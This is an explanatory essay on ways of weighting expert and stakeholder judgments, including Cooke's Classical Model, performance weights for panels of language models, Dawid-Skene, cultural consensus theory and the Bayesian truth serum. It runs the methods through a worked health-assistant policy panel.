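| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect match would need 4.5 hits in each of the middle intervals. The expert with ten hits in the second interval scores badly even though her ranges contained every true value, because all ten of her medians were too high.

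Small differences in the score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers except for four medians. The expert whose four medians exactly matched the true values scored 0.39, and the other scored 0.83. The scoring rule counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the interval below it, so her exact answers made her pattern of hits fit the expected pattern less well. They also show that the chi-square approximation is poor with ten questions. The score can reliably separate experts who differ enormously, and most panels include such experts.

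### From scores to weights

An expert can be well calibrated with ranges too wide to be useful, so analysts also compute an information score. For each question, they take the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and usually extend it by 10 per cent at each end. They then spread the expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals that the expert's percentiles mark off, and measure how far the result departs from a flat distribution over the whole range. *Experts in Uncertainty*, Cooke's 1991 book, gives the full theory, and *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to the 2020 article, gives the formulas.

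For a percentage, the range can be 0 to 100. An expert who gives 5, 15 and 25 then has an information score of 1.22, and one who gives 5, 40 and 90 has a score of 0.03. Halving the width of an expert's own ranges roughly doubles the score. The true value can affect the score only by stretching the overall range.

The weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off α:

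w = calibration × information if calibration ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

Suppose three experts have calibration scores of 0.83, 0.39 and 0.000005, and information scores of 1, 1.5 and 3. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.83, 0.585 and 0.000015. Without a cut-off, the first expert gets 59 per cent of the weight, the second 41 per cent and the third about a thousandth of 1 per cent. The third expert's confidence adds little to his weight because calibration scores vary far more than information scores.

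The cut-off encourages honesty because, with it, experts maximise their expected long-run score only by stating what they really believe. The theory does not fix the cut-off's value, so analysts choose the one that gives the pooled answer the highest combined score. In the example, a cut-off just above 0.39 would leave the first expert with all the weight. Analysts could instead search directly for the weights that give the pool the best score, but those weights often have little to do with how well each expert did, and experts might adjust their answers to influence the result.

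The analysts then take a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging the percentiles instead is easier and common, but it can produce nonsense. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. On the ground-beef question, the average of the 48 medians was 533, while the median of the pooled distribution was close to the true value of 200.

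Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues against averaging experts' single-number forecasts, whatever the weights. In data from many fields, extreme errors are so frequent that the average may never stabilize, and adding experts makes it worse. When experts give distributions instead, larger and more diverse panels do better, and performance weights improve the result further. The warning doesn't apply to ratings from 0 to 10, because the fixed scale limits how far any member can be from the others.

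### The evidence on factual questions

Early tests compared performance weights with equal weights on the same seed questions used to set the performance weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that performance weights did better in these comparisons in 32 of 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. But a method fitted to a set of questions will usually do well on those questions. To test whether the advantage would hold on new questions, the decision analyst Robert Clemen in 2008 removed one seed question at a time, recomputed the weights from the others and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two later analyses of this kind, by Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng, reached conflicting results.

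Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 chance of landing heads, another gives it 0.2, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts earn equal weights, and the pooled probability of heads is 0.5. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert earns four times the weight of the second on the remaining tosses. The pooled probability of heads rises to 0.68, so the removed tail gets only 0.32. Removing a head causes the same error in the other direction. Each removal therefore raises the weight of whoever did worst on the question used for the test.

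The example is extreme because the two experts are exactly tied. But the objection is sound, and it is strongest when there are few seed questions. Even in a nuclear safety study with 23 seed questions, removing one noticeably changed the experts' weights.

Colson and Cooke used a fairer test. They computed weights from 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits if there are ten questions). Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand. Cooke and colleagues later extended the data to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and performance weights did better in 42 of them.

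Performance weights had the higher combined score but were less well calibrated than equal weights. In the larger dataset, their average calibration score on questions held back for testing was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. They won overall because their pooled distributions were much more informative. That trade-off is usually worthwhile, since 0.43 is still respectable, but a developer who fears confident mistakes above all could reasonably prefer equal weights. The advantage of performance weights also varied between studies. In one on surgical procedures, they scored less than half as well as equal weights on the held-back questions. The best predictor of their success was whether the panel contained at least one very well-calibrated expert.

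Performance weights also improved simple predictions, but most of the gain came from asking experts for distributions and pooling them properly. The usual method, an equal-weight average of experts' medians, typically had errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times as large as those of an equal-weight pool of distributions. These ratios imply that the equal-weight pool's errors were only about 13 per cent larger than the performance-weighted pool's.

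Cooke invented the model and helped write both evaluations, so an entirely independent replication would be useful. Justin Eggstaff supplied the software for the 80 per cent test. His team had earlier found that performance weights did better in 45 of 62 mostly older studies.

### Skill, luck and the choice of score

An expert could do well on ten questions by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times per study. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should beat 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck may still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

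About three quarters of the 530 experts had poor calibration scores, below 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that their percentiles were accurate.

The choice of seed questions also matters. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) looked at where the true values fell within experts' distributions. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, differences between questions explained 55 per cent of the variation in these positions, and differences between experts explained less than 2 per cent. Experts therefore tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions, so a small or one-sided set of seed questions can give a misleading picture of a panel. The experts may still have differed in skill, because the measure compares only their average positions. An expert whose ranges are far too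 narrow can miss high as often as low and still have an ordinary average.

Even when organisers know the answer to every question, they must choose what to reward. Nane and Cooke compare two forecasters who each make 1,000 forecasts of rain, spread evenly over ten probabilities from 5 to 95 per cent. The first is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it rains exactly as often as she says it will. The second is badly calibrated, since it rains on 1 per cent of the days to which he gives a probability below one half and on 99 per cent of the others. But he has the better Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34, where lower is better, because he separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly. Anyone who knew his habits could correct his probabilities. Organisers would favour her if they weighted the forecasters by calibration, but him if they used the Brier score.

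### Weighting panels of language models

Developers also pool the answers of several language models, which are much easier to test than people because a model can answer hundreds of seed questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapted Cooke's idea to two standard sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, using a fifth of the questions in each subject as seed questions.

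In their formula, a model's weight in a subject depends on the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answers. At the standard setting, the weight is proportional to the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a model that always gave the right answer a probability of 0.8 would have twice the weight of one that always gave it 0.4. Unlike Cooke's formula, theirs has no separate term for information and no cut-off.

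| Panel and test | Equal weights | Majority vote | Performance weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models, MMLU | 93.9% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| Three strong models, MMLU-Pro | 86.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 92.1% | 92.3% | 94.3% | 93.5% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 83.8% | 84.2% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

Performance weights helped little when the models were similar and more when they differed in quality. Yet on the harder test, the weighted panel of seven was no more accurate than its best member. The gains were largest when Zheng and Zhang combined three real models with five artificial experts that were confidently wrong about economics. Accuracy on economics was then 67 per cent with equal weights and 89 per cent with performance weights.

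These gains depend on an answer key and on seed questions that resemble the real ones, as Zheng and Zhang acknowledge. A developer who uses several models to grade a health assistant's replies could weight the models this way for medical accuracy, but couldn't use the same weights to tell which model best judges whether a reply respects the user.

### How much weight a better judge should get

Dominik Klein and Jan Sprenger's *Modelling Individual Expertise in Group Judgments* (2015) describes a wide range of conditions in which unequal weights help even if organisers can recognise expertise only imperfectly. When members make independent estimates whose errors average zero, two conditions are enough: better members get at least as much weight as worse ones, and the ratio between any two members' weights does not exceed the ideal ratio, which is the inverse of the ratio of their error variances.

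For two members with error variances of 1 and 2, the ideal weights are two to one. Organisers who correctly identify the better member can overweight that member, up to five to one, before they do worse than with equal weights. If they give the worse member any extra weight, they do worse than with equal weights straight away.

Condorcet's jury theorem gives the benchmark for equal weights when there are two possible answers. If seven independent members are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 71 per cent of the time. A majority of 101 such members is right about 98 per cent of the time.

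When members differ in competence, simple majority voting wastes information. Suppose two answers, X and Y, are equally likely before anyone votes, and a member who is right with probability p votes for X. That vote is p/(1 − p) times as likely if X is correct as it would be if Y were correct. For independent votes, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The answer most likely to be right is therefore the one whose supporters have the larger total of

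log(p / (1 − p))

Under log-odds weighting, a member who is right 90 per cent of the time should outvote five who are right 60 per cent of the time but lose to six.

Suppose one panel member is right 90 per cent of the time and six others are each right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority vote is then right 79 per cent of the time, and a vote weighted by the log-odds of each member's accuracy is right 90 per cent of the time. But if the organisers mistakenly swap the strong member's weight with a weaker member's, the weighted vote is right only 63 per cent of the time. Independence also matters, because if the six weaker members all rely on the same website, their votes may supply little more evidence than one vote.

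### What happens without outcomes

Analysts must count how many true values fall in each interval to calculate a calibration score. If the question is whether an assistant should recommend a treatment or refer the user to a clinician, and no answer exists independently of the panel, there are no true values to count. The observed shares are then undefined, and so are the relative information, the calibration score and the weight. If a true answer exists but nobody can find it, the score is defined but analysts can't calculate it. The log-odds formula has the same problem because it depends on p, the probability of being right.

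Analysts could still calculate the information score, since it needs only the members' percentiles. But anyone can raise their score by giving narrower ranges, so weights based on it alone would reward confidence.

The log-odds formula also gives a weight of zero to a member who is right half the time and a negative weight to one who is right less often. This makes sense on a factual question, because a reliably wrong forecast is evidence for the opposite answer. But a weight meant to reflect a patient's right to a say could hardly be negative, because organisers would then be treating her support for a policy as a reason to reject it.

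Organisers might instead weight each person's value judgments by how well that person answers factual questions. Suppose members of the health panel take a quiz on treatment risks, and each clinician earns three times the weight of each non-clinician.

| Weights | A: recommend | B: lay out options | C: refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.43 | 6.00 | 4.14 |
| Each clinician counts three times | 3.64 | 5.82 | 5.91 |

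C moves from last place to first, although no member changed their mind or learned anything about the three policies. The formula gave the clinicians more say over how much a patient's wish for a direct answer should count because they knew more about treatment risks. C overtakes B once each clinician's weight passes about 2.9, so one more or one fewer correct quiz answer could change which policy is chosen.

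A ratio of three to one is also small for the Classical Model. Colson and Cooke report that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. If the gap between the clinicians and everyone else were that large, the clinicians would get practically all the weight, and the means would become 0.5 for A, 5.5 for B and 9.0 for C.

The extra weight triples the influence of the clinicians' own values, although defenders of the quiz could argue that the clinicians' ratings deserve more weight because they already include knowledge of the risks. Quiz results are also no evidence that skill at estimating risks carries over to moral questions. Skill does not always carry over even between factual tasks. In a 1988 study, Cooke, Max Mendel and Wim Thijs found that experts' results on general-knowledge questions did not predict their results in their own field. Hanea and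 Nane see no reason to expect good performance on one type of task to transfer to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another.

### The case for weighting moral competence

Even if medical knowledge doesn't qualify someone to make value judgments, something else might. People differ in moral judgment as they differ in other abilities. Some notice what a frightened user needs, can imagine lives unlike their own and reconsider when two of their views conflict, while others repeat whatever suits them. Most people know someone whose advice they would take on a painful decision, and hardly anyone thinks that the defenders of slavery merely had different preferences from its opponents.

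The philosopher Peter Singer defended this idea in *Moral Experts* (1972). Someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to collect the facts and think, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone with neither advantage. A clinical ethicist who has discussed hundreds of difficult cases has probably noticed considerations that a newcomer would miss.

If moral realists are right, the jury arithmetic also applies. A panel with one outstanding moral judge and six mediocre ones could lose 11 percentage points of accuracy by weighting them equally, and a health assistant may repeat the resulting mistake with millions of users. On this view, weighting members equally amounts to assuming they are equally reliable, which few people would assume about any other skill. People who reject moral realism can accept a weaker version of the argument, since they too may prefer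 judgments that are informed, consistent and impartial.

The argument shows that weighting stakeholders' judgments by moral competence could be worthwhile, but organisers can do this only if they know who is morally competent.

### The credentials problem

Michael Cholbi named this difficulty in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007). People who are not moral experts seem to lack the means to recognise those who are. Sarah McGrath makes a related point in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), that we have no independent way to check a supposed moral expert's record. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can check a forecast by looking out of the window, but to check an ethicist's answer to a hard case, they have to make a moral judgment of their own.

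Moral seed questions are a poor basis for weighting members. Everyone would pass easy ones, such as whether the assistant may deceive a patient for fun, and the weights would stay equal. People disagree about the answers to questions hard enough to separate the members, so the weights would depend on who wrote the answer key. Using questions on which nine people in ten agree doesn't solve this, because it would penalise members who see something that most of their contemporaries have missed. An early opponent of slavery would have failed such a test in many societies.

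Other credentials have similar problems. Philosophical training teaches people to construct arguments, but well-trained philosophers defend opposing views about duty, consent and the value of consequences. When they agree, it could be because they share an education. An admirable life may be a sign of good judgment, but people need moral standards to decide which lives are admirable. Organisers can also look for signs of good judgment in the members' answers, such as consistency, but a fanatic can be perfectly consistent.

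Later moral change doesn't supply the missing outcomes either. People today think the abolitionists were right, but they reached that conclusion by moral reasoning, which is the ability the test was supposed to measure. A view's survival through centuries of argument may be some evidence in its favour, as a realist might argue, but a developer choosing a policy for a health assistant can't wait that long.

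Moral experts may still exist. A patient may have good reason to trust her sister's judgment, and she can act on it without convincing anyone else. But a developer has to justify unequal weights to the members who lose influence, and they can reasonably ask how anyone knows that the favoured members judge better. Without known answers to check against, organisers can't even be confident that they have ranked the members' judgment correctly, which is what Klein and Sprenger's conditions require. The panel that weighted the wrong member fell from 79 to 63 per cent accuracy, and nobody would notice such a drop on a moral question.

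Despite the credentials problem, a member with unusual moral insight can still persuade the others in discussion, where they can judge her reasons for themselves.

### Where performance weights belong

Performance weights remain useful for the factual parts of a value question. They can also help when the question is what a defined population thinks, since organisers can base seed questions on the results of unpublished surveys.

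In an invented example, the health panel estimates what percentage of users who receive a recommendation will be hospitalised within 90 days. Each member gives three percentiles, which imply a probability that the true figure is above 1 per cent.

| Member | Probability that the figure is above 1% |
|---|---|
| Patients 1, 2 and 3 | 20%, 30%, 10% |
| Clinicians 1 and 2 | 70%, 80% |
| Family carer | 30% |
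| Hospital manager | 60% |

Equal weights give a pooled probability of 43 per cent. If each clinician has earned triple weight on relevant seed questions, it rises to 55 per cent. The organisers show the panel this estimate and ask everyone to rate the policies again, this time weighting everyone's ratings equally. Patient 1 may lower her rating of A because the risk is greater than she thought, or keep it at 10 because she wants a direct answer and accepts the risk. In either case, the clinicians' knowledge affects the result only as far as she thinks it should.

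The seed questions have to resemble the forecasts organisers want. Hanea and Nane recommend using exactly the same format for both. They also recommend at least 15 seed questions for an exercise with up to 35 questions of interest and a workshop of at least a day. Organisers should also test the weights on seed questions they have held back. If performance weights do better than equal weights on the questions used to set them but worse on the held-back questions, Colson and Cooke suggest that this may be a reason to use equal weights for that panel.

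Preparing good seed questions takes time and a specialist's help, and Cooke and colleagues consider qualified analysts even harder to find. A small developer may decide that this isn't worth the expense for every forecast. It can still ask members for percentiles instead of best guesses and pool the distributions with equal weights. That approach brought most of the improvement in prediction errors without any seed questions.

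## Weights inferred from the members' own answers

Seed questions take time to prepare, and nobody can write an undisputed answer key for a value question. Some methods instead infer competence from the members' own answers. Most of them assume that people who know the truth will agree with one another, while people who are mistaken will be mistaken in different ways. Every method assumes something about what good answers have in common, and that assumption may be false when members hold different values.

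The simplest inferred weight is the number of other members who gave the same answer. In the running example, four members like policy A (recommend a treatment) best and three like policy C (refer the user to a clinician). Each member who chose A agrees with three others and gets a weight of 3, and each member who chose C gets a weight of 2.

| Weights | A: recommend | B: lay out options | C: refer |
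|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.43 | 6.00 | 4.14 |
| By agreement | 6.28 | 6.00 | 3.39 |

A overtakes B, although the organisers have learned nothing about anyone's judgment. The larger bloc has gained only because it is larger. Equal weights already give it more say because it has more members, and agreement weights count those members a second time. A bloc of n members has a total weight of n(n − 1), so its influence grows roughly with the square of its size. If a panel of 100 divided 60 to 40, the larger bloc would have 69 per cent of the weight. Someone whose first choice nobody shared would have no weight.

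Few organisers would use such a crude rule, but more sophisticated methods can have the same effect.

### Dawid and Skene's model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often observers make mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true entries. The problem looks circular. Analysts who knew the right answers could work out each observer's error rates, and analysts who knew the error rates could work out the most probable answers, but they start with neither. Dawid and Skene's solution is to estimate the two in turn:

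1. Guess the hidden answer to each question, for example by taking the share of members who gave each answer as its probability.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and estimate how common each hidden answer is and how often each member gives each response to it.
3. Use the estimated error rates to recalculate the probability of each hidden answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

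In step 3, the probability that the hidden answer to a question is k is proportional to

p(k) × e₁(k, x₁) × e₂(k, x₂) × … × eₙ(k, xₙ)

Here p(k) is how common answer k is overall, x₁ is the first member's response, and e₁(k, x₁) is the estimated probability that she gives that response when k is right. *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (2018) measures a worker's ability by the full table of these probabilities, called a confusion matrix. Such a table could show that a clinician nearly always spots dangerous replies but also rejects many harmless ones.

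The model assumes that every question has one right answer. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), its key assumption is that members' responses are independent once the right answer is fixed. If two clinicians learned the same mistake from the same textbook, analysts would mistake their agreement for a sign of accuracy. A common version of the model also assumes that each person is equally likely to be right on every question. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) argues that this is unlikely when some questions are harder than others.

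Suppose the seven members of the health panel judge whether each of 20 replies is acceptable. They all agree on ten. On the other ten, the patients and the carer apply one standard, and the clinicians and the manager apply another that always gives the opposite verdict. Each side accepts half the replies in each set of ten. To simplify the arithmetic, the table gives each member a single accuracy instead of a full confusion matrix.

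| Round | Estimated accuracy of the four | Estimated accuracy of the three | Probability that the four are right about a disputed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 57% |
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 92% |
| 2 | 96% | 54% | Over 99.99% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | Practically 100% |

An accuracy of 50 per cent is no better than tossing a coin, so the clinicians and the manager have no influence over the disputed replies, though none of them made a careless mistake. If the two sides had disagreed about 12 of the 20 replies, the three members' estimated accuracy would have fallen to 40 per cent, and their approval of a reply would have counted as evidence against it.

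The result also depends on the starting point. If the analysts began by assuming the clinicians and the manager were right, the same steps would confirm that assumption and give the other four members an accuracy of 50 per cent.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that treating disagreement as noise silences minority perspectives, particularly on subjective tasks such as judging toxicity. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points to a similar problem in RLHF. Dawid and Skene's model can make this problem worse than a plain majority vote would, because it turns a four-to-three split into near-certainty, whereas a vote count would show the split.

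### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists face the same difficulty when informants disagree about their own culture. A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder proposed a solution in *Culture as Consensus* (1986). For yes-or-no questions, they assume that an informant knows the culture's answer with probability D, called competence, and otherwise guesses. Two informants with competences D₁ and D₂ who answer independently give the same answer with probability (1 + D₁D₂) / 2. Analysts can therefore estimate the product of the two competences by doubling the share of questions on which the informants agree and subtracting 1.

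Three informants are enough to find each one's competence. Suppose the first and second give the same answer to 86 per cent of questions, the first and third to 72.5 per cent, and the second and third to 70 per cent. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. The square of the first informant's competence is 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. The second informant's is 0.8 and the third's is 0.5. Analysts then weight the informants' answers by competence to estimate the culture's answer key.

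Before they do this, they test whether a single answer key fits the data. They use factor analysis, a method for finding how many underlying patterns explain a set of correlations. By a common rule of thumb, the first factor should be at least three times as large as the second, and no informant should have negative competence.

The health panel would fail this test. Members of the same side always match one another, but the two sides match on half of the 20 replies, as they would by guessing. The first factor has a size of 4, only 1.3 times the second factor's 3. The analysts should conclude that the panel has no shared answer key and end the analysis. Dawid and Skene's procedure includes no such test, so cultural consensus theory is safer for a developer who doesn't know whether the members share a standard.

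However, the test can miss a division. If a panel of 100 split 80 to 20 with the same pattern of answers, the ratio would be 4 and the panel would pass, but the 20 would have an estimated competence of zero and therefore no weight. Questions on which everybody agrees also raise the ratio. Two equal blocs reach the threshold of 3 if they agree on three quarters of the questions, so organisers could get a divided panel to pass by adding uncontroversial questions.

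In this theory, competence means knowing a culture's shared beliefs, so the theory suits questions about a community's standards. But a member may know that people in her community expect patients to defer to doctors and still think patients shouldn't. If the developer asks what she thinks is right, her competence is no reason to give her answer more or less weight.

### The Bayesian truth serum

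The psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec took a different approach in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each member answers a question and also predicts what share of the panel will give each answer. A member who chose answer k receives the score

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

where x̄ₖ is the share of the panel that chose k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is the member's own prediction for answer j. The constant α is positive and sets the importance of the second term.

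The first term is positive when an answer is more common than the panel predicted. The second term measures the accuracy of the member's predictions and is zero at best. Popular answers have no automatic advantage. If 70 per cent of the panel chose an answer but the panel predicted 80 per cent, the first term is negative.

The scoring encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who favours policy C will usually expect more support for C than the rest of the panel does, so she should expect C to turn out more common than predicted. Prelec proved that honest answers maximise a member's expected score if the panel is large, everyone else answers honestly, all members start with the same prior beliefs about the population, and members who share an opinion draw the same inference from it. These conditions are demanding, but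 none requires a right answer to exist. A developer could use the scores to pay people for sincere value judgments.

An honest judgment can still be wrong. Suppose a large panel splits in the same proportions as the seven members, with 57 per cent choosing A and 43 per cent choosing C. A's supporters predict that 80 per cent of the panel will choose A, and C's supporters predict that 70 per cent will choose A.

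| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share (geometric mean) | First term | Total score if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 76% | −0.28 | −0.41 |
| C | 43% | 24% | 0.59 | 0.55 |

C's supporters score higher because the panel underestimated how many of them there were. A's supporters may have been just as sincere. If the developer used the scores as weights, 57 per cent of the panel would have negative weights.

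Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy went further in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017). They proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one with more support than the panel predicted. Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect others to make this mistake, while people who make it expect nearly everyone to agree with them. If 35 per cent answer no and the panel predicted only 25 per cent, the rule picks no, which is correct.

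The rule works here because the people who know the answer also understand why others get it wrong. Value disputes can produce the same numbers when neither side has that kind of knowledge. A minority may predict the majority's opinion well because its members live and work among the majority, while the majority rarely hears from them. The minority's view will then be surprisingly popular whether it is wise or foolish. A developer could learn that the majority underestimates how many people disagree with it, and this would be worth telling the panel before a discussion, but it is not a reason to adopt the minority's policy.

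### Consistency between repeated judgments

A member's own answers can also provide evidence, without any comparison to the rest of the panel. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index starts from the idea that a good judge responds differently to different cases and similarly to the same case when it comes up again. It is the ratio

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Analysts usually measure discrimination as the variation between cases and inconsistency as the variation between repeats of the same case, using the mean square for both.

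For example, two members each rate three replies twice. The first gives them 9 and 8, 5 and 5, and 1 and 2. Her discrimination is 24.5 and her inconsistency is 0.33, so her index is 73.5. The second gives 7 and 5, 4 and 6, and 4 and 4. His discrimination is 2 and his inconsistency is 1.33, so his index is 1.5. His ratings vary nearly as much between two readings of the same reply as between different replies.

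The index has some success on tasks with known answers. In small trials, people's rankings on the index correlated with their accuracy rankings at about 0.5 in mental arithmetic and about 0.7 in golf putting. In putting, closeness to the group's average had a stronger correlation, 0.89. The golfers were all aiming at the same target, so their average shot was a good substitute for the right one. There is no reason to expect the same from a divided panel, because its members may have different goals.

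The index needs a weaker assumption, that competent judges discriminate consistently, which is true, but incompetent judges can do so too. A member who gave 10 to every reply that mentioned a doctor and 0 to every other reply would have an infinite index. The index would be low for a thoughtful member who found most of the replies about equally good. Using it as a weight would therefore favour people who apply simple rules. Filtering out inconsistent annotators has the same drawback.

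Coherence scores measure whether a member's answers fit together. If a clinician gives a 70 per cent chance that most users will follow the assistant's advice and a 50 per cent chance that this won't happen, at least one of her estimates is wrong, because the two should add up to 100. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues showed in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) that giving more weight to coherent forecasters can improve a pooled forecast. For value judgments, an equivalent score would check for contradictions between a member's stated principles and verdicts, or for circular preferences in paired choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

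If a member's answers contradict each other, that is a good reason to ask her what she meant, but two members can hold opposite moral views and both be consistent. Patient 1 could believe that users always have a claim to a direct recommendation, and clinician 1 that they never do, and neither would lose points for inconsistency.

### Reasons, confidence and other proxies

In *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) tested whether other features of people's answers could replace seed questions. They compared 21 ways of pooling probability forecasts, many of which weighted forecasters by something measurable that might correlate with skill.

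| Proxy | Why it might indicate skill |
|---|---|
| A narrow range around the estimate | The forecaster may know more |
| A large change after discussion | The forecaster is open to other people's arguments |
| Estimates such as 63% instead of 65% | The forecaster makes finer distinctions |
| Longer comments | The forecaster is more engaged |
| More distinct reasons | The forecaster has considered more of the question |
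| A high quiz score | The forecaster knows the subject |

Three datasets included outcomes to test the methods against. Two came from the forecasting tournament that also supplied data for the earlier IDEA study. The third came from a two-day workshop in 2019, where participants estimated the chances that 25 findings from the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Only the workshop dataset had enough information to run all 21 methods.

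Most of the methods outperformed the simple average and the median by small margins. Average Brier scores (where lower is better) ran from 0.11 to 0.15 on the workshop data and from 0.09 to 0.10 in one of the tournament datasets. Four of the five methods with the best Brier scores on the workshop data used the width of people's ranges, which is modest support for asking for ranges.

When Hanea and colleagues weighted participants by the number and diversity of their reasons, the pooled forecasts had some of the worse Brier scores, even though a preliminary analysis had found that participants who gave more distinct reasons were more accurate on average. The researchers suggest that participants, who could talk to one another in person, may not have written down all their reasons.

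The method that did best overall takes the forecasters' unweighted average and pushes it towards 0 or 100 per cent, whichever is nearer. At the setting used for the workshop data, an average of 60 per cent becomes 77 per cent. This helped because the average was already on the correct side of 50 per cent more than 84 per cent of the time. Hanea and colleagues also used the known outcomes to choose how hard to push. Organisers could not do that for a value question, where the same adjustment would only exaggerate whatever the majority thinks.

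They conclude that it is unclear whether weighting by proxies is worthwhile, and they advise caution because most of the proxies could be tested on only one small dataset. That conclusion is fair given the weak evidence, which concerns questions of fact. The evidence is even weaker for value judgments, because researchers have no outcomes against which to test a proxy.

Some of these proxies would also be unfair to members of a stakeholder panel. A clinician who is used to writing reports may give five reasons for policy C, while a patient may support policy A for the single reason that it is her body. Counting reasons would favour the clinician. Grading the quality of the reasons instead would require a judge, whose own values would influence the grades. Weighting members by how much their answers changed after discussion would penalise anyone who had considered the question carefully beforehand.

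### Separate answers for separate groups

A panel may contain both careless members and sincere dissenters, so organisers need a way to give careless answers less weight without also discounting sincere dissent. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, treat disagreement as error on factual tasks and as information worth keeping on subjective ones, but they add that tiredness, inattention and unclear instructions cause errors on subjective tasks too.

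Kraus and Kroll also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They describe how UCLA researchers wrote strict rules for classifying violence on television. The raters agreed, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, built a model to separate carelessness from dissent. It assumes that each question has one right answer per subpopulation, instead of one for everybody. Each annotator has a competence θ, the probability of paying attention to a given question. An annotator who is paying attention gives their group's answer, and otherwise follows a personal habit, such as usually clicking "yes". The model estimates the groups' answers and the annotators' competences together, much as Dawid and Skene's model does for a single set of answers.

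They first tested it on artificial data, where they knew the true answers. They simulated 150 annotators, about 80 per cent in a majority group and the rest in a minority group, and 500 questions with two possible answers. Each question received five answers. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often annotators answered at random.

As the groups disagreed more, five older methods, including majority voting and Dawid and Skene's model, became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers, though it was less accurate for the minority because there were fewer minority annotators. Its estimates of individual competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model from 2013 that assumes a single right answer. Ivey and colleagues observe that organisers who used the older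 kind of model could mistake good annotators who disagreed for poor ones.

Identifying a small group's views took many more answers. When the minority made up 30 per cent of the annotators, five answers per question were enough for 92 per cent accuracy on its views. When it made up 10 per cent, even 15 were not enough. This is another reason to reserve seats for small groups instead of just collecting more answers from everyone.

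Other research also suggests that panels need to be fairly large to reveal where people disagree. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. A model needed about ten labels per pair to learn roughly how opinion was distributed, but 20 to 50 to learn which pairs people disagreed about most. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ on other tasks.

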